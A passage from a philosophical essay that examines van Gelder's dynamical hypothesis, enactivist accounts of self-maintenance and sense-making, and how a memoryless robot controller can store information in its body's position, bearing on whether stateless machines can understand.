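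The reply works only if his definition excludes digital computers, and Chater and Hahn argue that it doesn't. They consider a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Let the distance between two of its states be the fewest steps it takes to get from one to the other. If the machine goes from A to B to C, B is at distance 1 from A, and C is at distance 2. At every step the machine moves to a state at distance 1, so its behaviour is systematically related to distance, and it seems to be a dynamical system by the original definition.

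Van Gelder calls this a clever trick. He doubts that the measure is always a proper distance, with good reason, since a distance has to be the same in both directions and a machine that goes from A to B may have no way back. More importantly, we can't know these distances until we know what the machine does, whereas we could measure the angle between two positions of a governor's arm with a protractor before we knew anything about how governors behave. Van Gelder therefore concedes that his definition was too broad, and adds the requirement that the distances be specifiable independently of the system's behaviour.

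This seems to meet the objection, but only by making the hypothesis depend on a rather technical condition. Randall Beer, who builds simulated agents and is sympathetic to dynamical methods, doubts that any definition can achieve what van Gelder wants. In his 1998 commentary, he argues that computation and dynamics are both such broad frameworks that there is no fact about which kind of system a cognitive agent is. He thinks the useful question is which framework better explains a particular ability. In a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer adds that the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

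*Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use* defends a more ambitious view against Beer, that processes are the basic constituents of reality and stability is what needs explaining. If so, people are dynamical, but so are stones and pocket calculators, and calling something dynamical no longer helps to distinguish things that can think from things that can't.

Other dynamicists used the term "dynamical system" more widely, as did van Gelder in an earlier paper. That paper, *The Proper Treatment of Cognition*, treats the main schools of cognitive science as disagreeing about which kind of dynamical system to use. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, argued that cognition takes place in certain non-computational dynamical systems. By 1998 he preferred to count any system as dynamical if its present state determines what it does next, which includes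 digital computers and makes being dynamical a matter of degree. Van Gelder objected that this would exclude models with an element of chance, such as decision field theory. The definition can easily include them if the state fixes probabilities instead, but this gives the broad sense of the term, in which even a tally counter is a dynamical system.

### Is the governor a good model of a mind?

Van Gelder suggested in 1995 that cognitive systems might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, in ways that matter for explaining them. Eliasmith asks what the likeness is supposed to be and considers three possibilities.

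The governor gives dynamicists a less precise standard of comparison than the Turing machine gives their opponents. A Turing machine is a mathematical object with an unlimited tape, and mathematicians have proved it equivalent to other models of computation, so there is a precise sense in which another system does or doesn't belong to the same class. The governor is a finite physical device, and we have no comparable criterion for deciding whether a brain is "relevantly similar" to it. The governor also isn't a basic building block, as an artificial neuron is in a neural network, and van Gelder never claims that it is.

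Eliasmith concludes that the governor is only an analogy. Van Gelder draws from it the morals that fundamentally different kinds of systems can perform the same task, that a system needn't be computational to perform a cognitive task, and that cognitive systems may be dynamical. Eliasmith replies that researchers working on neural networks had been saying this for years.

He also doubts the evidence that the analogy extends to higher thought. Van Gelder's example in 1995 was a relative of decision field theory, presented as a model of choosing between options with different attractions and drawbacks. The version van Gelder described mainly covered when to eat, a problem that all animals face and that is quite different from a difficult personal decision.

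In his 1998 replies, van Gelder answers the related worry that dynamical models work at the wrong level. He insists that the hypothesis is about whatever level best explains each performance, and that the models can be as complex as that requires. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it means that the governor provides very little support for it, since the hypothesis now depends on how well the more complex models do.

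### Does the angle of the arms represent the speed?

Van Gelder also used the governor to argue that a system can respond intelligently to its situation without representing it. He uses "representation" to mean something that stands in for a state of affairs and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards it. The angle of the governor's arms is the obvious candidate for a representation, because it goes up and down with the speed of the engine.

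Van Gelder gives several reasons for denying that the arm angle represents the speed. We can explain everything the governor does with the equations, without mentioning representation. Correlation isn't enough, since many things are correlated without one representing the other. The angle also matches the speed only once the arms have settled. In the earlier example, the spindle was already turning at 6 radians per second while the arms were still at the angle for 5. Finally, the arms and the engine continuously affect each other, a relationship he considers too subtle to describe as one thing representing another.

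The philosopher of science William Bechtel disagreed in a 1998 paper. On his account, the valve has no direct access to the engine's speed. It responds to the angle of the arms, which varies with the speed, and so it ends up roughly where it should. The angle therefore stands in for the speed, and the valve mechanism uses it. In the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument admits that Bechtel may have been partly right.

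By van Gelder's definition, Bechtel seems to have the better case that the governor has representations. The delay isn't a serious problem, because a thermometer also takes a while to register a fever and we still use it to represent the patient's temperature. And two things can affect each other while one carries information about the other. But this makes representation very common. If the governor has representations, so does the float in a toilet cistern, and then having them is hardly a sign of understanding.

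Van Gelder's position on representation was less radical than many readers supposed. In 1998 he pointed out that most dynamical models of cognition do contain representations, and that his target was digital computation. A representation might be an attractor, for instance, which is a state that a system tends towards, as the governor's arms tend towards 57 degrees. Eliasmith had already objected to this, asking why the angle of the arms doesn't count as a representation if so many different things in a dynamical system can.

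The dispute over whether the governor has representations matters little to the question of persistence, because the governor has the same state and feedback either way.

### Quantities that the models hold still

Dynamical models treat some quantities as fixed, even though they can give the impression that everything in a mind is constantly changing. In *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* (2022), the philosophers of science Naftali Weinberger and Colin Allen point out that the equation for the governor's arms treats the engine's speed as a constant, although the purpose of a governor is to change that speed.

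This is legitimate because the equation describes where the arms are heading at the present speed, and a second equation describes how the speed responds to the valve. Together, the two equations let modellers follow the whole system as it changes. Modellers also treat the linkage between the arms and the valve as perfectly rigid, so that it acts instantly. Weinberger and Allen call such models hybrids because they combine quantities that vary with quantities the modeller chooses to hold fixed.

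Van Gelder argued that the governor's operation is smooth and continuous, and that any division of it into steps would be arbitrary. Weinberger and Allen reply that even if he is right about the governor, the smoothness of the equations doesn't show that more complicated systems can't be divided up. In one case they discuss, Beer and his colleagues found that a simple machine with a few separate states captured much of what their evolved agents did. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a commentary on the 1998 paper, Mitchell similarly expects a full account of cognition to use both computational and dynamical ideas.

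An argument that understanding needs constant change, and that static machines therefore can't understand, has to specify what must change and over what period, because the same quantity can be fixed over a short period and change over a longer one. The friction at a governor's hinges is a constant over a minute but a variable over ten years of rusting. Similarly, a person's vocabulary hardly changes during a conversation but grows a great deal during childhood.

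### How agents work, and what makes them cognitive

Van Gelder himself set the most important limit on the dynamical hypothesis. Crudely put, he writes, his question is "not what makes something cognitive, but how cognitive agents work". He relies on our ordinary sense of which things are cognitive.

Ronald Chrisley, another commentator, considered this a weakness. The hypothesis doesn't give a sufficient condition for cognition, since the solar system is dynamical and doesn't think. It doesn't give a necessary condition either, because van Gelder restricts it to natural (evolved, biological) agents and takes no position on whether a digital computer could have cognition of its own. Van Gelder accepted this description but denied that it was a fault. He compared the hypothesis to the discovery that living things on Earth are made of cells, which was a great discovery even though it doesn't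 explain what it is to be alive.

Suppose someone nevertheless tries to use the hypothesis against a stateless device that answers questions. The argument would have to go like this:

1. Every natural cognitive agent is a dynamical system at the level that explains its cognition.
2. This device is not a dynamical system at that level.
3. Therefore this device is not a natural cognitive agent.

The conclusion follows, but we already knew it because someone built the device. To conclude that the device isn't cognitive at all, we would need the much stronger premise that only dynamical systems can be cognitive. Nothing in van Gelder's case supports that premise, and the first lesson he draws from the governor makes it harder to defend. If fundamentally different kinds of systems can regulate an engine, we need a special reason to think that only one kind can understand a sentence.

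Even the stronger premise wouldn't separate systems that have a state from systems that don't. The odd-or-even device described earlier has a state, but there is no relevant distance between its two states, so it isn't dynamical by van Gelder's narrow definition. A light, stiff lever is arguably quantitative in state, because the other end rises in proportion to how far one end is pushed down. But the lever's position depends only on where someone is holding it now, not on where it was before.

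If the hypothesis is true, human thinking consists of quantities that influence one another as they change, and we could reasonably expect a person to stop thinking if those changes stopped. But a stateless system that answered questions, drew inferences and coped with new cases would be doing these things in some other way, and van Gelder's hypothesis gives no reason to deny that it understood. Anyone who wants to deny it needs an account of what makes a system cognitive, such as that of Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, who look for the answer in how living things maintain themselves.

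## Self-maintenance as the condition for meaning

In *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, Barandiaran and Moreno take up the question of what makes an agent cognitive, which van Gelder set aside. They argue that nobody can fully explain how cognitive agents work without answering it.

Their answer belongs to enactivism, the view that cognition is the activity by which a living or otherwise self-maintaining system makes its surroundings meaningful to itself. Froese and Stapleton describe it as combining phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience), the philosophy of the organism and the science of complex systems.

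According to enactivists, sugar means something to a hungry bacterium because the bacterium will die without food, while room temperature means nothing to a thermostat because the thermostat stays intact whether the room is warm or cold. If all meaning depends on whether something affects a system's survival, then self-maintenance is the kind of persistence that understanding requires.

### Jonas on purposes in machines

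The idea has roots in a dispute about machines that seek goals. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), tried to define purpose by observable behaviour, without reference to a system's internal workings. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final state in which the system has a definite relation to another object. They called purposeful behaviour teleological if negative feedback also controls it, so that the system uses its remaining error to correct its course. By these definitions, a missile homing in on an aircraft has a purpose in the same sense as a cat stalking a bird.

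The philosopher Hans Jonas attacked this account in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). According to Barandiaran and Moreno, he argued that the account makes falling apart the main purpose of every machine, because all machines end up in that state. This is a reasonable objection to the definition of purpose, but it doesn't affect the definition of teleology. A rusting car doesn't correct for anything that slows the rust, so it isn't using feedback to fall apart.

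Jonas has a better argument about failure. The cyberneticists compared a machine with badly adjusted feedback to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth. Jonas observes that the patient is presumably distressed, whereas the machine could "just as well" be enjoying its "wild oscillations", which in effect means that it feels neither distress nor enjoyment. We can call the machine a failure because we know what its designer wanted, but Jonas thinks the designer's wishes have no place in a description of how the machine works.

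Distress is an experience, so this version of the argument is about consciousness rather than understanding. Later enactivists have mostly looked for a kind of failure that a biologist could identify without knowing what the organism feels. For this they drew on another of Jonas's ideas, that living things have purposes of their own because they have to keep themselves alive.

### From autopoiesis to sense-making

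In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave this idea a more exact form, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which in turn keep regenerating the network. The full definition, which *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) quotes, adds that the components must make the system a distinct unit in space. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than car factories. A cell is autopoietic, because it produces most of what it consists of, including its membrane.

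Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this with an imaginary protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. It runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste and M is a molecule that joins the membrane. B and C appear once on each side, so they cancel when we add the reactions together:

A + F → 2A + W + M

Each round therefore uses one molecule of food and yields an extra A, a molecule of waste and a piece of membrane. The membrane stops A, B and C from drifting apart, which would end the reactions, and the reactions replace the membrane molecules that decay. If the membrane lets food in too quickly, the protocell bursts, and if it lets food in too slowly, the cycle runs down.

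Varela later generalised autopoiesis to operational closure, which also covers systems that don't manufacture themselves as a cell does, such as the nervous system. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, explain it by imagining a scientist who interferes with one process at a time. If she changes the setting on a thermostat, the room settles at a different temperature. If she unplugs the air conditioner, nothing regulates the temperature at all, so the air conditioner enables the regulation and doesn't merely influence it. A set of processes is operationally closed if each process enables, and is enabled by, at least one other process in the set.

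In the protocell, the membrane and the reactions depend on each other. A system with this kind of closure can still depend on things outside it, as the protocell depends on food. Plants similarly have a one-way dependence on the sun.

Closure alone is easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson mention cellular automata, which are grids of squares that a computer updates by a simple rule. Each square may keep its state only because its neighbours keep theirs, which is enough for closure. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add precariousness, the condition that each process would stop or run down without the network, whatever outside support it had. They call a system autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious. Such a system is always decaying and lasts only because its processes keep making up for one another's decay.

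Precariousness also puts enactivists at odds with functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is what its parts do, not what they are made of. Di Paolo and Thompson argue that precariousness is a lack of permanence that comes with being a material thing, not something a part does. In a computer simulation of a cell, the membrane decays only because the programmer included a rule for decay, and the programmer could delete the rule. So they deny that a simulated cell is autonomous.

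But an autonomous system might still do nothing about threats to its existence. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) aims to fill this gap. Suppose a protocell can survive with between 2 and 10 units of food inside it. It is in more danger at 9 units and rising than at 6, but if it carries on unchanged until it bursts, its behaviour doesn't reflect the difference. An adaptive protocell would detect the rise and let in less food before it reached 10. Adaptivity is this capacity to detect and correct drift towards the limits of survival. It lets a system treat conditions as better or worse while it is still alive, instead of merely being alive or dead.

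An adaptive, autonomous system engages in sense-making when it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to what they mean for its own continued existence. Di Paolo and Thompson identify cognition in its most general form with sense-making, and they describe the link between body and cognition as "constitutive and not merely causal". A constitutive claim like this could rule out understanding in a machine no matter how well the machine performed.

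In *Mind in Life*, Thompson (2007) developed these ideas into a general account of the mind, in which life and mind share the same basic organisation. One of his examples is that sugar is food only in relation to an organism that can use it, and nothing in the molecule alone makes it food.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. It moves in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly and sets off in a random new direction. It compares the present sugar concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier, rather than comparing the concentrations at its two ends. If the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble.

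This is enough to get it to the sugar. Suppose it can only swim directly towards or away from the sugar, at 20 micrometres per second, and half its runs go each way. Runs towards the sugar last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second. A typical pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres closer and then 20 micrometres further away. If we ignore the time it spends tumbling, it gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds.

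Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* that, from the bacterium's point of view, there is only a quantity that rises and falls, and no space. The bacterium therefore never works out where the sugar is.

To make the comparison, the bacterium must carry a state from one moment to the next. But a small robot could do the same with a light sensor and one stored number. Enactivists think the bacterium makes sense of its surroundings because its swimming helps sustain the metabolism that makes swimming possible.

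### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues begin with the ordinary idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to some goal, and derive three conditions for agency from it.

The first is individuality, which requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A gas in a container does not meet this condition, because only the container holds it together. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer to count as an individual, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because it makes its own boundary.

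They call the second condition interactional asymmetry, meaning that the system must be the source of its activity. This is hard to define. The source of the energy can't decide it alone, because a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistics about what influences what aren't enough either, because a person diving into the sea and a person falling off a cliff interact with gravity and the air in almost the same way for most of the drop.

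Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent can sometimes change the terms of its interaction with its surroundings. In slightly simplified notation, they write

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S).

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. Each affects how the other changes, under a set of conditions Q, and p stands for the conditions in Q that the agent can alter. The third equation applies only at certain times. While the diver stands on the cliff, the ground holds her up. When her muscles contract (a change in S), she loses contact with the ground (a change in p). She then falls because of gravity, but at a time she chose.

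The remaining condition is normativity, which requires an agent's activity to succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the agent itself. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body, so they meet the other two conditions, but we don't regard them as actions. It isn't enough for a system to benefit. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting. A cell may also benefit when water or sugar seeps through its membrane, though it has done nothing to bring this about. A bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions.

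They then define an agent as an autonomous system that adaptively changes its interaction with its environment in ways that help sustain some of the processes that constitute it. In their view, being alive is sufficient for agency, at least when the organism has to regulate its interactions, but it isn't necessary. Barandiaran and a colleague have since applied the three conditions to ChatGPT.

Bacteria have agency in this sense, so it isn't sufficient for understanding as people ordinarily think of it. An enactivist who argues that a machine can't understand because it lacks such agency has to show that understanding requires it.

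### The argument from self-maintenance

Enactivists don't usually set out their case line by line, but the argument seems to be this:

1. A system can understand only if things mean something to it.
2. Things can mean something to a system only if it has norms of its own, by which they are good or bad for it.
3. Only precarious self-maintenance gives a system norms of its own.
4. The system in question does not maintain itself.
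5. Therefore it does not understand.

The argument is valid, and it counts equally against feedforward networks and against recurrent networks that carry a rich state from step to step but rely on people to build and power them.

In the first premise, "mean something to" a system could mean to matter to it or to be understood by it. Someone can understand a bus timetable for a city she will never visit without caring about it. An enactivist would probably reply that she learned to read because other things mattered to her. The premise would then be that a system can't understand anything unless some things matter to it. This is more plausible, and one reason to believe it is that any sentence has endless consequences, most of them useless, and Di Paolo and Thompson hold that living things determine which are relevant by their need to stay alive. But a machine might get its standards of relevance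 from the task it has been given, and it isn't obvious why that would prevent it from understanding the task.

The second premise has some support because understanding can go wrong, and to misunderstand is to fall short of some standard. But the standard doesn't have to belong to the one who falls short of it. A calculator that returns 54 for 7 × 8 is wrong by the standards of arithmetic, and so is a child who gives the same answer, whether or not either loses anything by it.

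The main alternatives to the third premise are that norms come from designers or from natural selection. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, reject designers for much the same reason as Jonas: the designer or user of a machine decides what counts as a malfunction, and even which bits of metal count as its parts. In their earlier paper they also reject natural selection, at least on its own. They observe that we could select cars for their colour without giving a car the purpose of pleasing us. That example isn't very persuasive, because a car's colour doesn't do anything in the car. A heart that was selected because it pumps blood does seem to have pumping as its function.

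Pacific salmon are a problem for the premise. They swim hundreds of miles upriver to spawn, and then die. Their journey can clearly succeed or fail, but it does nothing to keep the salmon alive and a great deal to kill them. So either some norms don't come from the individual's self-maintenance, or something other than the salmon's body is maintaining itself. (Critics also charge that the premise is circular, because it builds survival into the definition of a norm.)

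### A flame, a thermostat and a cell

A candle flame, a thermostat and a cell show how much each enactive concept contributes to separating living things from everything else.

| | Operationally closed? | Precarious? | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes. Heat vaporises the wax, and burning the vapour produces heat. | Yes | Apparently not |
| Thermostat and heater | Only if the on-off cycle counts as the system | The cycle is, but the parts are not | It corrects the temperature of the room, not threats to itself |
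| Living cell | Yes. The membrane contains the reactions that rebuild it. | Yes | Yes, when it regulates what it takes in or where it goes |

The flame isn't autopoietic, because it makes neither the wax nor the wick and has no membrane. But it seems to be autonomous by Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. Barandiaran discusses similar cases, including tornadoes and the rolling currents that form in a shallow layer of liquid heated from below. He accepts that they maintain themselves in a rudimentary way but denies that they are agents, because a tornado can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. The same appears to be true of a flame in a draught.

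So adaptivity has to exclude the flame, and it isn't clear that it does. The tip of a modern braided wick curls into the hottest part of the flame and burns away, which keeps the wick from growing too long and helps the candle burn steadily. The flame thus alters its own fuel supply in a way that sustains it. An enactivist could reply that the flame doesn't detect anything, and that the candle maker arranged for the wick to curl. But nobody arranged for the flame to need fuel, and it is hard to define "detect" for a bacterium without making detection either trivial or mental.

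The thermostat raises the opposite problem. It turns the heater on, the heater warms the room, and the warmth makes the thermostat turn the heater off again. The cycle stops if either device fails. Taken as a process, it arguably satisfies closure and precariousness, but it has no norm of its own. It would continue just as well at 15 degrees as at 20, so the conditions for its continuation don't explain why 20 is the right temperature. The conditions for a cell's continuation do explain why too little food is bad for it.

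Engineers can close this gap. In many older gas heaters, a pilot flame warms a thermocouple, which turns heat into electric current. The current holds open the valve that supplies gas to the flame. If the flame goes out, the current stops and the valve shuts. The flame, the current and the open valve each depend on the others, and a cold thermocouple is bad for all three. If someone added a device that shielded the flame whenever it began to flicker, the heater would apparently be adaptive too.

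Few people would say that gas meant anything to such a heater. The natural response is that the heater doesn't make its own valve or thermocouple, whereas a cell makes its membrane. This distinction is sensible, but it restores the requirement of material self-production, which operational closure was supposed to remove.

### Is the bacterium only a feedback controller?

Cummins (2020), in *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account*, complains that enactivists keep returning to the same simple model of a cell in a dish, with one glucose sensor connected to its means of propulsion. He thinks this model cell is formally "not terribly different from a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile", since it uses feedback to approach a set point. A user chooses the thermostat's set point and a programmer chooses the missile's target, but enactivists say the cell's target is its own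 persistence.

Cummins is sympathetic to enactivism, but he wants its supporters to admit that they are the ones describing the cell in terms of purposes. We can describe the chemistry step by step, with each process producing the next, without mentioning purposes. We start to speak of purposes when we consider the cell in its surroundings. Likewise, we describe a heart as a pump, rather than as a mass of contracting tissue, when we are interested in the whole body.

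Enactivists had part of a reply ten years earlier. In 2010 Matthew Egbert and colleagues built a computer model of a bacterium whose movement depends on its metabolism. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that some real bacteria work this way. Some species aren't attracted to a chemical they can't use, even if it excites the same sensors as a food. Blocking the metabolism of one food stops them from swimming towards that food but not towards others. When another usable chemical is already present, they no longer swim towards any of the foods the researchers tested.

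Egbert's model reproduced several of these patterns. It moved towards resources and away from substances that inhibited its metabolism, and it stopped searching when resources were abundant. Cummins counts the model among the many versions of the swimming cell, but his description of a single sensor connected to a propeller doesn't fit it very well.

The evidence doesn't cover every bacterium, though. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't metabolise. *E. coli*, the standard example of sense-making, is therefore more like a thermostat than some other bacteria are.

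A link between behaviour and energy supply isn't enough. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when the battery is low and ignores it when the battery is full. But the robot can sit with a flat battery for a month and work as before once recharged, while a cell that runs out of energy falls apart. The better reply to Cummins is therefore about precariousness. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that the cell's goal is also the condition for its existence, whereas a thermostat exists independently of the temperature it controls. Bich and Arnellos make a related point against reading autopoiesis through the work of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, arguing that autopoiesis necessarily involves self-production and intrinsic instability.

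This establishes a real difference between a cell and a thermostat, which a scientist could confirm by interfering with each. It doesn't fully answer Cummins, because the claim that falling apart would be bad for the cell goes beyond the chemical fact that it will fall apart without sugar. Someone who thinks "bad for the cell" is only our way of describing the chemistry can accept every experimental result.

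### "The mind has a life of its own"

Some enactivists, including Maturana and Varela in their early work, held that living is sufficient for cognition. Barandiaran and Moreno disagree, arguing that "the mind has a life of its own". A person's thinking can go badly wrong while the body is healthy. They suggest that the opposite of cognitive success is something like coma, madness or a loss of coherence in behaviour, rather than death or illness. If so, the norms of thinking can't simply be those of staying alive.

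Their explanation begins with the nervous system. Metabolism builds neurons and keeps them alive, but it does little to determine what they do. An animal's neural activity and what it is sensing predict its next movement much better than the state of its kidneys does. The nervous system is therefore a new domain, in which new patterns can arise and maintain themselves.

Barandiaran and Moreno use the term "dynamic structure" for a pattern of neural activity involved in a particular way of dealing with the world. The pattern produces behaviour, and the results of that behaviour keep the pattern stable. If the expected results don't follow, the pattern may change or dissolve. Dynamic structures also come to depend on one another, so the collapse of one can destabilise others. On their view, a system is cognitive when its neural activity mainly serves to preserve these interdependent patterns.

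A habit can maintain itself. For example, a woman can speak Welsh with her neighbours because she is fluent, and she stays fluent because she speaks it with them. If she stopped for long enough, her Welsh would fade, but this would not threaten her life. Enactivists use the term sensorimotor autonomy for a network of habits in perception and action that sustain one another in this way.

Barandiaran and Moreno's example is a dog called Coggy, who is usually friendly to strangers and especially to his owner, Phil. One day Phil comes home smelling different, and Coggy barks at him. They find this hard to explain by evolution, metabolism or learning, and think Coggy is reacting to the breakdown of his habit of recognising Phil. This is possible, but the example is weak because animals have good reasons to be wary when something familiar changes, and natural selection could have favoured that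 general wariness. Barandiaran and Moreno also accept that engineers could evolve a robot that reacted in the same way, so their argument depends on an internal difference between the dog and the robot. They admit that nobody has studied the overall organisation of brain activity at the scale needed to confirm this difference.

Still, the view would help with the salmon, whose journey upriver could have norms that come from the organisation of its behaviour, even though the journey destroys its body. The view also accounts better for understanding, since someone who realises that two of her beliefs contradict each other has a problem whether or not it will affect her health.

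The norms no longer have to be about survival, but Barandiaran and Moreno still require a metabolising body. Their definition of cognition, which covers any possible creature, requires the self-maintaining patterns to exist within a system that also constructs itself materially, so a robot with self-sustaining habits and a factory-made body wouldn't qualify as cognitive.

They explain why a body matters to animals. Early in life, the parts of the nervous system that regulate the body help determine which patterns of behaviour last. A pattern that leads to injury tends to disappear, and one that leads to food becomes stronger. As the web of patterns grows, the patterns depend more on one another and less directly on the body. Later, emotions can help keep the web coherent even when the body is in no danger. This explains how such a web forms and stays in order, but it doesn't show that a web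 with the same organisation, formed in some other way, would fail to be cognitive.

*Defining Agency* is less restrictive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes in an autonomous system to be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and movement, or social habits. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that their three conditions don't mention being alive, and uses the enactive account to argue that groups and human-machine systems can be autonomous agents. In his 2025 paper, Barandiaran chooses not to start from robots, because they depend on people for their design and continued existence.

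If only metabolism can provide norms, it is easy to show that an ordinary computer has none. If self-maintaining habits can provide them too, the fourth premise is harder to establish, because we would have to find out whether the machine had patterns of behaviour that lasted only because it kept engaging in them, and whether it acted to preserve them. Including habits makes the enactivist account of human thought more plausible, but it also means that enactivists can infer less from a machine's lack of metabolism.

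### From sugar to sentences

Suppose a traveller reads a notice that says "The ferry does not run on Sundays". To understand it in the working sense, she must be able to conclude that she can't cross by ferry this Sunday, apply the rule to a Sunday next year, and see that a timetable listing a Sunday sailing contradicts it. A bacterium does nothing much like this when it responds to sugar. It responds to whether the concentration around it is rising or falling. It can't respond to the absence of sugar in another dish next week, and it has no equivalent of "not" that it could combine with each of its responses.

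Di Paolo and Thompson accept that people solve abstract problems, but they say that this narrower kind of cognition presupposes sense-making. This is surely right historically, because people evolved from organisms that could feed themselves long before any of them could talk. But it doesn't follow that understanding a sentence partly consists in self-maintenance. Every mathematician who has solved an equation was alive, but staying alive isn't part of solving an equation.

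Enactivists have tried to bridge the gap through social interaction. In 2007 Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo introduced the idea of participatory sense-making, in which people make sense of things together by coordinating their bodies. Sometimes an encounter takes on a pattern that no participant intended, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor and keep blocking each other by stepping to the same side. In other cases people direct each other's attention, or create something neither could have made alone. De Jaegher and Di Paolo treat such encounters as themselves autonomous, provided the participants also remain autonomous. This gives enactivists a source of norms beyond the individual body, since a gesture can fail because the other person didn't take it up.

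*Linguistic Bodies* (2018), a book by Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and De Jaegher, takes this as the starting point for an account of language. The account proceeds in stages, each meant to resolve a tension in the one before. Some acts need two people, as when one person gives an object and another takes it. Such an act can go wrong if the two are poorly coordinated, so people develop further acts to regulate it, such as holding out a hand to ask for something. A community comes to share these regulating acts and use them in many situations. People then take turns in dialogue, learn to report what others have said, and eventually address words to themselves. The book calls a person a linguistic body if he or she has taken over other people's ways of speaking and must keep making them his or her own.

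This is a more promising way to connect metabolism to language than comparing sugar directly with sentences. It explains why words have standards of correct use that no individual's metabolism could supply, and it fits the fact that children learn to speak by interacting with other people. It also treats the traveller's notice as part of a practice of telling people things, which she joined long before she wanted to catch a ferry.

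But the stages describe how creatures that already make sense of their surroundings could come to understand language. The argument from self-maintenance depends on the stronger claim that this is the only way to come to understand it. Someone might accept this account of how people learn to talk and still think that a system could acquire the same abilities from the enormous amount of text people have written.

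## Memory held in the body and surroundings

Enactivists attribute sense-making to the whole organism, including its body and its interactions with its surroundings. Even someone who rejects the rest of their view has reason to look beyond the network that controls a robot or an animal, because a controller, the part that turns sensor readings into movements, is rarely a system on its own. Its outputs move a body, and the body's new position affects the controller's next inputs, so a stateless controller might be part of a system that has a state.

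### A robot in a corridor

Imagine a small wheeled robot that enters a wide corridor near the middle. A lamp just inside is either red or green. At the far end, out of sight of the lamp, there is a door on each side, and a white line on the floor just before the doors. The robot should leave by the left-hand door if the lamp was red and by the right-hand door if it was green. Its controller has no memory and follows these rules:

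| What the sensors register now | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Red lamp | Heads forward and to the left |
| Green lamp | Heads forward and to the right |
| No lamp, no line | Drives straight on |
| White line, wall close on the left | Turns left |
| White line, wall close on the right | Turns right |

If the lamp is red, the robot drifts to the left-hand wall and slides along it until the lamp is behind it. It then drives straight on beside the wall and turns left at the white line. The colour of the lamp has determined which door the robot takes, but the record of that colour was kept in the robot's position, not in the controller.

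We can write this as three rules, where o is the sensor reading, a is the action, p is the robot's position and x is whatever comes from outside, such as the colour of the lamp:

oₜ = h(pₜ, xₜ)

aₜ = f(oₜ)

pₜ₊₁ = g(pₜ, aₜ)

The controller is f, which is stateless. But if we substitute the first two rules into the third, we get

pₜ₊₁ = g(pₜ, f(h(pₜ, xₜ))).

This has the same form as the earlier rule for a system with a state. The system needs one bit of memory, as did the listener who had to remember whether a noun was singular or plural. Here the bit is which wall the robot is next to.

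Moving the robot would show that its position is the record of the colour. If someone picks it up halfway along the corridor and puts it down by the opposite wall, it will leave by the wrong door. A robot that had stored the colour in a memory chip could still leave by the right one. If the corridor is so narrow that the robot touches both walls, the robot with no internal memory can't do the task.

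### Reactive controllers in simulation

A reactive controller responds only to its present input. In 2005 Eduardo Izquierdo-Torres and Ezequiel Di Paolo tested how much a simulated agent with such a controller could do, using two tasks that seem to need internal states. In one, the agent had to orient itself by sight even when its sensory input was inverted. In the other, it had to tell objects apart.

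Sensory inversion looks like a serious problem for an agent with no memory. If its left and right sensors may be swapped, an object that registers on the right could be on either side, and the agent can't remember whether its last move brought the object closer.

An invented example shows how such an agent could still succeed. Suppose an object falls for 15 steps while the agent moves sideways at 2 units a step. The agent moves towards the side on which the object registers for the first 5 steps, and away from that side afterwards. The agent stays still whenever the object is directly overhead.

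Suppose the object starts 6 units to the left. With normal sensors, the agent gets underneath it in 3 steps and stays there. With inverted sensors, the object registers on the right, so the agent moves right and is 16 units away after 5 steps. Then the rule reverses. The object still registers on the right, but the agent now moves left and gets underneath it in 8 steps, with 2 steps to spare.

This controller needs to register only which side the object appears on and how far it has fallen, and both are in its present input. By the time the rule reverses, an agent with normal sensors is already under the object, so if the object still appears to one side, the sensors must be inverted. The agent's earlier movements have removed the ambiguity, and the distance the object has fallen determines when the rule reverses.

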